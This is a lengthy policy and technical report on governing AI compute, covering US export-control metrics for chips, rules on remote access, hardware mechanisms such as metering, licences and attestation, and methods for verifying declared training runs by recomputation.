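The allowance for chips without HBM is more awkward, because it also benefits some AI chips. On conventional hardware, the absence of HBM is decent evidence that a chip is for phones, cars or laptops. But a processor that keeps a model's parameters in SRAM also has no HBM, because SRAM is faster. It gets the higher allowance for the same design choice that makes it good at inference. It probably needs the allowance, since its memory contains so many transistors, but BIS is unlikely to have intended it for AI chips.

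The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened these rules in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. None of the changes listed in BIS's summary alters the TPP formula. Officials are relying less on the transistor count and more on who the designer is, which at least works for any type of chip.

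### A second number for China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse a licence for any controlled AI chip going to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The change covers exports from the United States itself and has many conditions.

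BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 qualifies comfortably, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X does about 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, and its bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes per second. The limits appear to have been set by rounding up the MI325X's figures.

The bandwidth limit addresses the weakness the H20 exposed. When a model writes text for a single user, the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory for each token. If these take up 70 gigabytes, a chip with a bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second can't produce more than about 93 tokens per second, however fast its arithmetic is. (Serving many users at once lets them share each read.) DRAM bandwidth captures this constraint, which TPP doesn't measure, provided the parameters are stored in DRAM.

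That proviso matters because of how total DRAM bandwidth is defined. It counts traffic between the processor and DRAM chips, whether in the same package or elsewhere, but not traffic to SRAM on the processor. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report a DRAM bandwidth of zero for a chip that holds all its parameters in SRAM, even if the chip reads them far faster than an H200 can.

The notes are meant to stop designers from hiding memory traffic. Exporters must include all traffic to DRAM in the DRAM figure unless it is part of "interconnect bandwidth", which they also have to report. But interconnect bandwidth excludes traffic to other chips in the same package, so if a maker stacks a separate SRAM chip on top of its processor, the traffic between them falls into neither figure. Processing in memory raises a similar question, because when arithmetic happens inside a DRAM chip, much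 of the data never leaves the chip and there is little traffic to report.

BIS also requires an independent test, which its earlier ratings lacked. Before export, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test the chips in every shipment, or a sample of them, and confirm that TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are "at or below" the declared figures.

It is hard to establish a chip's maximum speed by testing it. A laboratory can measure how fast a chip runs one program, but it can't rule out that another program or a change to the chip's settings would make it faster. Engineers can at least calculate a ceiling for a GPU and see whether the test result comes close to it. For an analog or spiking chip, they would first have to agree on what the ceiling is.

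The policy also limits the total TPP of a product shipped to China to half the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States. Since every unit of a product has the same TPP, this is equivalent to limiting the number of units, and it would work just as well if the chip's TPP rating were meaningless.

### Adding up a data centre

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note from the law firm Wiley. In November 2026, BIS sharply narrowed that exemption. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says it aims to bring the rules for remote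 access closer to those for physical shipments.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data to work as one. An operator also needs a licence if it starts such a service later with chips it already has. Commercial recommender systems, like those of online shops and social networks, are exempt.

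For H200s, the limit works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 757 chips stay under the limit and 758 exceed it. 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about 386 days to reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, or half as long with 8-bit numbers. A customer just under the limit could still train a fairly large model, but slowly.

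BIS had added up TPP before, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced and has now formally withdrawn. The rule required buyers in some allied countries to send BIS a certificate for large shipments. A summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes, gives the limit as 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H200s. The new limit is about a twentieth of that.

A sum of ratings has the same faults as the individual ratings. A customer renting Blackwell Ultras, which have a TPP of 60,000 each, reaches the limit at 200 chips. Those 200 chips do about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ dense 8-bit operations per second, whereas the 757 H200s allowed under the same limit do 1.5 × 10¹⁸. A customer who wants to train with 8-bit numbers is therefore better off renting the older chip. If a data centre contained analog chips with no agreed TPP, its operator couldn't tell whether the data centre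 was over the limit.

The limit also applies to capacity rather than the amount of computing done. A company that rents 700 H200s for five years stays below it, while one that rents 800 for a day exceeds it, even though the first gets about 1,600 times as many chip-hours. But officials can check capacity by counting chips, whereas they would need records of use to limit the computing done.

### How the US replaced an earlier metric in 2006

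The US has changed its measure of computing power for export control before. From the early 1990s it rated whole computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula counted operations on longer numbers for more and had rules for combining processors within a machine.

It suited a market in which very fast computers were special products from a few makers. By the late 1990s a buyer could get similar speeds by linking many ordinary computers, none of which came near the limit. Congress's auditors reported in December 2000 that controls on individual machines could not prevent this, and that the CTP measure was out of date. Meanwhile, the government kept raising the limit as ordinary processors got faster. By 2002 it stood at 190,000 for countries such as China and Russia.

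In April 2006 BIS replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP) and set the new limit for those countries at 0.75 "weighted teraflops". To find a computer's APP, the exporter takes each processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers.

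The two weights reflect the fact that a peak operation is more useful on some machines than on others. A vector processor counts for three times as much as an ordinary one with the same peak speed, presumably because it wasted less of that speed on the scientific problems that worried officials. TPP has no such weights. A regulator who wanted to keep TPP for new classes of chip could add them, but would need good measurements to set them and a clear rule for which chip belongs to which class.

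The three metrics also disagree about how much a short number is worth. This table gives the credit for one operation, with a 64-bit operation as 1:

| Bit length | CTP | APP | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

APP counts only arithmetic at 64 bits or more, which was reasonable when the worry was simulations of nuclear weapons. But an AI chip with no 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is on 8-bit numbers. Sixteen years after BIS adopted APP, the shift to lower-precision arithmetic had made it useless for rating the most sought-after chips. BIS kept APP for ordinary computers and wrote a separate entry, 3A090, for AI chips.

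## Meters, licences and attestation built into the chip

An export rating describes a chip when it is sold, but not where the chip is later or what its owner runs on it. Some researchers therefore want chips to include hardware-enabled mechanisms, features that record or limit how the chips are used.

Nearly all of these features need a unique secret key, stored where the chip's owner can't read it. They also need signed firmware, which is low-level software that the chip runs only if it carries the maker's digital signature. Neither depends on how the chip does arithmetic, so any digital chip can have both, and so can an analog chip with a digital controller.

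### Metering

A meter is a counter inside the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how a regulator could come to trust its readings:

1. The chip generates a pair of keys. The private key stays inside, and the regulator gets the public one before any measurement starts.
2. The meter records the chip's activity, ideally in a protected area that the owner can't alter.
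3. The chip signs the reading with its private key.
4. The regulator checks the signature with the public key, which confirms that the reading came from that chip.

The signature doesn't show that the meter counted the right thing. The left-hand column below gives the quantities that O'Gara and colleagues list, and the right-hand column gives weaknesses that follow from the chip designs described earlier.

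| What the meter counts | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- |
| Uses of floating-point units | Misses integer and analog arithmetic |
| Uses of integer units | Misses floating-point and analog arithmetic |
| Data moved to and from memory | Misses most of the work if the parameters stay in SRAM or the memory does the arithmetic |
| Data sent between chips | Misses work that stays on one chip |
| Energy | Gives different readings for the same job on more and less efficient chips |
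| Clock cycles | Needs a clock, and a known amount of work per cycle |

If a regulator wants to meter only one thing, clock cycles are a good choice, according to earlier work by James Petrie that O'Gara and colleagues cite. They are easy to count, fairly hard to tamper with, and roughly proportional to the operations used in training.

A cycle count gives an upper limit on the work a chip has done. A chip with 250,000 multiply-accumulate units does at most 500,000 operations per cycle, so in 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six days at two billion cycles per second, it can't exceed 5 × 10²⁰ operations. At 40 percent utilisation, it does 2 × 10²⁰. But calculating the limit requires knowing the maximum work per cycle, which is the chip's rating in another form. If nobody can agree on a rating for an analog chip, counting its cycles won't help much.

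Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but also the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia built them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect real GPU activity from timing and memory measurements, without trusted counters. It assumes that the owner may have tampered with both the GPU and the computer that controls it. The method relies on the architecture of modern GPUs, so each different kind of chip would need new measurements.

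### Licences that run out

A regulator could also require a licence to keep a chip running. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the licence is a small signed file that permits a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. The chip checks three things before accepting it:

- The signature must match the regulator's public key, which the maker has stored in permanent memory. This stops owners from writing their own licences.
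- The serial number must be higher than that of the last licence used. This stops them from using one twice.
- The device number must match the chip. This stops them from sharing one licence among many chips.

A meter then counts down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner gets a new licence. One version, from the research organisation RAND, would cut the chip's performance to 1 percent of normal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes both licences and fixed caps on operations in its plan for a "pause button", a global system for halting training runs above a certain size.

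The most detailed circuit design, also by Petrie, would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block would have its own allowance and control logic the chip needs to work, so an attacker would have to defeat thousands of them. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the number in an H100. Ansari thinks this transistor budget looks tight once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

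Stopping an unfamiliar chip is easier than measuring its work. In an analog accelerator, a security block could switch off the converters that carry numbers into and out of the array. A licence could then run for a fixed period, such as three months, which would require a secure clock but no count of operations. The licence would limit how long the owner could use the chip without approval, but not how much computing the owner did in that time.

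A licence measured in clock cycles has loopholes even on a GPU. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gets about twice as many operations from the same allowance. An owner could also leave chips idle and save up the allowance for one large run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests reducing this risk by requiring usage reports.

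### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or work. On the H100, it relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at the factory. At startup, the chip checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and it can then sign a report for an outside party to verify. The H100 also has a trusted execution environment, a mode that shields code and data from whoever runs the machine.

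Petrie and Aarne describe how companies such as EQTY Lab want to use these features to document training. The hardware signs a record of the software and data loaded for a job. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures to see what ran. The auditor can also calculate the training compute without a meter, by taking the number of parameters and tokens from the logs and using the model method.

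Such records cover only the chips and jobs the developer chooses to show. In April 2025, Nvidia's version was also limited to a single server, and Nvidia didn't claim it could withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

A chip's key can also help establish where the chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. With several servers, a regulator can narrow down the area. An owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. A more serious attack is to copy the key into a second device and leave that device in the permitted country. The method needs a protected key and a network connection, which almost any kind of chip could have.

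### Attestation on Graphcore's processor

The strongest evidence that these features can work outside GPUs comes from Graphcore, a British chip company. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team from Microsoft and Graphcore built a trusted execution environment into Graphcore's GC200 processor. The GC200 has 1,472 small cores, each with its own SRAM, about 900 megabytes in total.

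The team added three main parts:

- A security microcontroller on the circuit board holds the secret key and signs the reports. It generates the secret itself when it first starts up, so even the manufacturer never sees it.
- A trusted mode prevents the host computer from reading the processor's memory or changing its settings. The only way out is a reset that wipes the memory.
- Encryption engines sit on the path between the processor and the host, and encrypt or decrypt data at the full speed of the connection.

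To run a job, the model's developer compiles and encrypts the program, and the data owners encrypt the training data. The microcontroller then wipes the processor's memory, records its settings and signs a report that identifies the job. Once the developer and the data owners have checked the report, they release their keys and training begins. The trained model leaves the processor in encrypted form.

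The on-chip additions took up less than 1 percent of the chip and required no changes to its cores or memory. The team measured the slowdown by training image-recognition networks of three sizes. Protection increased the training time of the largest by 3 percent, from 1,089 seconds to 1,123, and that of the smallest by 58 percent, so the paper's headline figure of "less than 5%" doesn't hold for all the tests. The team attributes nearly all of the overhead to slow prototype firmware that sets up the encryption engines, and expects the start-up delay to be negligible in training runs that last days or weeks. That is plausible, but the team didn't test a run that long.

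The GC200 is easier to secure than a GPU in two respects. Its working data stay in SRAM inside the chip, so it has no external memory traffic to encrypt. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic to HBM on an H100 would take about 11 percent of the chip's computing power. The GC200's compiler also plans every calculation and data transfer in advance, whereas host software directs a GPU during the run. An auditor with the compiled program could therefore work out how many operations each training step takes, and would then need only the number of steps to calculate the total.

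The prototype fell well short of what a regulator would need. It used one processor and left the links between processors unencrypted. It also lacked a planned check that the decrypted program matched the one named in the report. The team left attempts to break the system for later work. The GC200 is still a clocked, digital and programmable chip, so the experiment provides little evidence about analog arithmetic.

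### Limits on links between chips

A regulator could also restrict large training runs by limiting the connections between chips. In the "fixed set" version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, chips communicate at full speed only within a group authorised in advance. The US Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside such a group, according to Ansari. An H100's fastest links run at 900 gigabytes per second. In the "adjustable cap" version, each chip checks the identity of the others before exchanging data and connects to only a set number of them. A regulator can raise or lower that number.

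One way to enforce either version is to have each chip encrypt everything it sends, so that whoever hands out the decryption keys decides which chips can work together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the H100's fastest links would reduce its computing power by about 3 percent. Any digital chip could have the necessary circuits.

The right cap, however, depends on the chip. A limit of 1,000 chips allows ten times as much computing if each chip is ten times as fast, and a wafer-scale processor does within one chip work that would otherwise require linking many. A regulator would have to limit the group's total capacity instead, which again requires a rating.

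Developers could also get round the limits by sending data through the host computers, or by using a few tampered chips to pass averaged updates between groups that are supposed to be separate. Some training methods need little communication anyway. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

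### The FlexHEG design

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) combines most of these ideas. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". This processor could sign a certificate that a model took fewer than, say, 10²⁵ operations, without revealing the exact number. The owner could show the certificate to a regulator or a foreign government.

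The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking a large job that has no licence. Depending on the agreement, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set those rules. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its keys and, optionally, destroys the chip.

Petrie and Aarne favour a version in which all data entering or leaving the chip pass through a component called an interlock. They say that the interlock can treat the chip as a "black box", which should make it easier to adapt to new designs. They also explain how interlocks could count the operations behind a model trained on many chips:

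1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each interlock starts a count at zero.
2. The interlock adds up the operations its own chip performs.
3. When the chip sends data, the interlock attaches a list of every chip that has contributed so far, with each one's count.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own list. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.

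The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the interlocks kept only running totals, B's total would be 3,000, including A's 2,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the list, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in all. A list of a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data chips normally exchange.

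A developer could still disguise the results of an earlier run as fresh data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for outside data or that the system accept it only after a delay. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ operations and its results could not be used for three months, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ operations would need ten runs, with nine delays totalling 27 months.

Step 2 is the difficult step for an unfamiliar chip. The interlock can track data between chips of any kind, but it can't count the operations inside one. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting that number from performance counters, the program or the power consumption, all of which require knowledge of the chip. Alternatively, the developer could declare each operation, such as a matrix multiplication of a certain size, and the guarantee processor could recompute a random sample. The count would then come from the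 mathematics of the declared job.

Some of the engineering also depends on conventional hardware. The guarantee processor could go in HBM, which Petrie and Aarne call an important part of all leading accelerators, but a chip that relies on SRAM has no HBM. For a quick retrofit, they prefer the network card, which carries traffic between servers but not over the faster links within a server. Sealed enclosures need spare chips to cover for failures, and spares are easier to substitute when a central switch connects the chips than in the grid that Google uses for its TPUs.

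Building these mechanisms into chips would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. They think a retrofit might take two to four years if all went well. They also expect that state attackers could probably break today's best enclosures. Ansari argues that protection needn't be perfect if tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find, because even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one without being noticed.

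### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. "Near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without new fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. None of the mechanisms covered here is rated currently deployable.

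| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- |
| Checking a chip's location with software | Near-term |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation that can withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering of operations | Requires R&D |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Link limits built into the chip | Speculative |

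The FlexHEG rating may be slightly harsh, since Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, though that prototype is far from the full design.

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work and draw heavily on the H100. Ansari acknowledges that the survey doesn't systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware. The Graphcore prototype is some evidence that the near-term rating for attestation also applies to other digital processors, but there is no similar evidence for metering on an analog or spiking chip.

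### What is on sale, and what US law requires

The features already on the market exist for commercial reasons. Nvidia sells attestation and encryption to cloud customers who want to protect their data. Intel has sold licences, under the name Intel On Demand, that unlock extra functions on its processors. Regulators could build on both, but neither gives them a trustworthy count of AI computing.

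The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site would also qualify, so the mechanism need not be built into the chip. Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, since a buyer who knows the date can move the evidence.

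As of 18 November 2026, the Act was not yet law, and Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's own engineers may disagree. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an *MIT Technology Review* interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman co-sponsoring the bill, who said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that they could track the chips. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

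The bill requires that officials be able to tell when a chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't. A mechanism could meet this requirement without recording any of the chip's operations, so an analog chip with a protected key could comply as well as a GPU could.

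## Checking a declared workload by running it again

A declared training count usually depends on the developer's own figures for parameters and tokens. A verifier who doubts those figures can do a recomputation check, repeating part of the job and comparing the results with those on record. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, three of which include reruns of declared workloads.

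### Shavit's proposal

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and detailed version for large training runs. A large model has too many parameters for one chip, so each chip holds a part of them and updates that part at every training step. The scheme uses this as evidence:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the job, copies the parameters from HBM and saves a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. The timing is random so that the developer can't swap in other parameters just beforehand.
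2. The developer keeps a record of the training: the settings, the data in order, and full copies of the model at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips, read the hashes and ask for the training record behind each one.
4. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, repeats the training steps in between and compares the result with the later one. A small difference is acceptable.

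If the record holds up, the verifier can apply the model method to it, which needs no chip rating.

A rerun on its own can only confirm work that the developer has declared. The hashes are there to expose the rest, because a chip from a secret run would carry a fingerprint that no declared run explains. Shavit estimates how many chips inspectors would need to examine. A run of about 10²⁵ operations spread over a year would occupy 314 H100s at full speed. Suppose those chips are among 100,000 that the developer owns, and each chip saves a hash every ten days on average. Inspectors would then have to examine 771 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of catching the run. (They need the chip's speed to work this out, so a rating comes in here after all.)

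Forged records are a harder problem. A developer could claim, for instance, that the parameters on a chip were the random starting values of a run that had barely begun. Shavit suggests requiring developers to generate starting values from a known formula and a short seed, and to commit to their training data in advance. But Shavit leaves a provably secure protocol as an open problem, and other researchers had already fooled proof-of-learning, the 2021 method that Shavit adapts.

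### How much to rerun

Suppose a record has 200 training steps, 10 of them are false, and the verifier reruns 10 steps at random. The chance that the first is sound is 190/200, the chance that the next is sound too is 189/199, and so on. The chance that all ten are sound is the product, 59.1 percent, so the verifier catches the developer 40.9 percent of the time. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning, gives a chance of 22.8 percent if five steps are false and 5 percent if one is. With 10 false steps, rerunning 50 steps instead of 10 would raise the chance to about 95 percent.

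With a very long record, the length hardly matters:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false entries)^(number of samples)

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) applies this to a company that serves a model to customers and falsifies 0.1 percent of its records. A verifier who reruns 3,200 records has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false one. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and records of 6,000 tokens each, rerunning them takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about an hour on one H100 at full speed.

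Random sampling is much weaker when a developer concentrates the hidden work in one place. If half a training run were hidden across many declared steps, a few samples would probably expose it, but the developer could instead put all of the hidden work between two neighbouring checkpoints, leaving only one false segment to find. The parameters would probably move unusually far in that segment, so it makes sense to check the largest changes first, as proof-of-learning did.

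Xia and colleagues tested an auditor that takes about 80 percent of its samples from the 15 percent of steps that look most unusual, judging by the reported error and the size of the parameter change, and the rest at random. In two tests where the cheat had quadrupled the size of the training updates at some steps, this cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent compared with purely random sampling. For skipped updates, which didn't stand out, the audit took 38 percent longer. The team also decided how many samples to take based on which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

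### Why honest reruns disagree

A 32-bit floating-point number has room for only about seven significant digits. Near 10⁸, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again. The order of additions therefore matters:

- (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0
- (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

A GPU adds up long rows of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with just four products, which should add up to 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020 and its L40S returns 0.

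Such differences can spread. When a model generates text, one different token can change everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, although the model always chose the most probable next token. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so two runs drift apart.

Little of the variation between runs is truly random. Cankaya got identical bits from repeated runs when the type of GPU, the software and the batch size stayed the same. Companies that serve models process requests in batches whose size varies with demand, which can change the order of additions. The only randomness in these tests came from a few routines in which parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. So the main reason GPUs rarely reproduce a result bit for bit in practice is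 that nobody has recorded and recreated the exact conditions.

### Making the bits match

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, use rounding to remove differences between the results of different GPU types. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most discrepancies because they start in the last digits. A discrepancy remains when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

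The method produced exactly the same trained models on three types of Nvidia GPU, both for an image-recognition network with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. It made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The GPT-2 logs took about 20 megabytes per step, less than a 140th of the space needed to save the model at every step. However, Llama 3.1 405B has about 3,500 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The method also requires arithmetic in a higher precision than the finished model needs, while AI chips have been moving to lower precision.

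Another approach is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that does this, and reported an overhead of around 60 percent for training or running a billion-parameter language model on an A100. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) then used RepOps for the entire pretraining of a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get the same bits. This requires every chip to match the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes the other chips do the same.

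The work on OPEN-1B is the best evidence that a workload run on one kind of chip can be checked by recomputing it on another. But its matrix multiplications run several times slower than standard ones, which a frontier developer is unlikely to accept. Shavit thought it would be much harder to get developers to accept even a 20 percent overhead than a 1 percent overhead.

The overhead is lower if the auditor has the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. Recording the training in a repeatable way slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 percent, nearly all of it because operations had to run in a fixed order.

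A verifier can also imitate the developer's chip without changing the developer's software. Badash and colleagues fed carefully chosen numbers to the matrix units of three generations of Nvidia GPUs to work out how the units add and round. This let them reproduce large matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Cankaya extended the idea to complete layers of a language model and matched the results of four types of Nvidia GPU to the last bit. The developer only has to record the type of GPU, the exact parameters, how the job was split among chips, the software versions and the batch sizes.

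That emulator doesn't yet cover the backward pass, so it can check inference but not training. It also depends on months or years of work by other people to figure out how Nvidia's chips do arithmetic. Researchers would have to repeat that work for a new digital chip unless its maker published the details.

Exact matching can also reveal undeclared requests that an operator has slipped into a batch. The extra requests may change the order in which numbers are added when processing the declared ones, so a rerun with the declared batch size would give slightly different bits. Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results, so this check can miss extra requests. It also fails if the operator uses software that makes results independent of batch size, though such software otherwise helps verifiers.

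### Accepting a near match

Several methods for checking inference allow for small differences instead of removing them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate values inside a model. Rounding errors affect large activations less than small ones, so the provider records only the 128 largest in the final layer, once every 32 tokens. Each record takes 258 bytes instead of 262 kilobytes. The verifier recalculates the values and accepts them if the differences stay below set limits. In the team's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even when the verifier used a different type of GPU.

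Karvonen and colleagues argue that TOPLOC's fixed limits miss subtler changes, such as some forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. One version of their method, DiFR, needs no activations. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the provider and verifier agree on a random seed. More than 98 percent of the verifier's tokens then match the provider's. The verifier measures how far off the mismatched tokens are and averages over many tokens. This reliably detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, and a version that compares compressed activations needed only two.

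The tolerance has to be wide enough for all the hardware that an honest provider might use, which gives a dishonest one more room. With one of the three models, the difference between A100 and H200 GPUs was enough to hide a slight increase in the randomness of the model's choices. When the provider and verifier both used H200s, the method caught it. (A different way of averaging also helped.)

More recent methods extend the idea. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning as well as inference, rerunning blocks of the job inside a secure enclave. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares a provider's results with an idealised full-precision calculation and tests whether the difference is typical of the rounding errors in an honest run. This seems the most promising basis for checking an unfamiliar chip, since the reference calculation isn't tied to any one GPU. Someone would still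 have to measure how much honest results from the new chip usually differ from the reference.

Badash and colleagues object that a tolerance offers no guarantee against someone who hides harmful changes inside it. Xia and colleagues add that small permitted errors can accumulate into a real change in the model. These objections are strong if the aim is to rule out a backdoor, but weaker if it is to count operations, because a developer hiding half a training run has to falsify much more than the last few digits. The undeclared requests in a batch are an exception, because their only trace is in those digits.

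### Three conditions for a rerun

A training count can be perfectly correct on a chip that doesn't meet the following conditions, but a verifier couldn't confirm it by recomputation.

- The verifier needs the same hardware as the developer, or hardware that can produce compatible numbers. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection, so that the developer can load confidential data and models without leaking them, but warns that keeping compatible machines there may be quite challenging. It would be harder still for a chip that only one company makes and uses.
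- The error must have a known limit. For GPUs, Karvonen and colleagues find it by running honest jobs on trusted machines. An exact match is out of reach for an analog chip whose noise changes from run to run, so a verifier would need a tolerance even when using the very same chip.
- The verifier must be able to get a full copy of the model's state. The parameters alone aren't enough to restart training. Xia and colleagues also save the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. On a GPU, software can copy all of this from memory, but a neuromorphic chip that learns by changing its own connections may not let anyone read them out.

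## Reading workloads from power and network traffic

A rerun alone can't expose a job that nobody declared. To find one, a verifier needs evidence of what the machines are doing, preferably from an instrument the developer doesn't control. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose sensors that measure physical quantities such as power, and taps on the cables between chips. Engineers could add some versions of both to existing data centres. In most experiments so far, researchers have tried to tell whether a machine is training a model or running a finished one.

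### The rhythm of training

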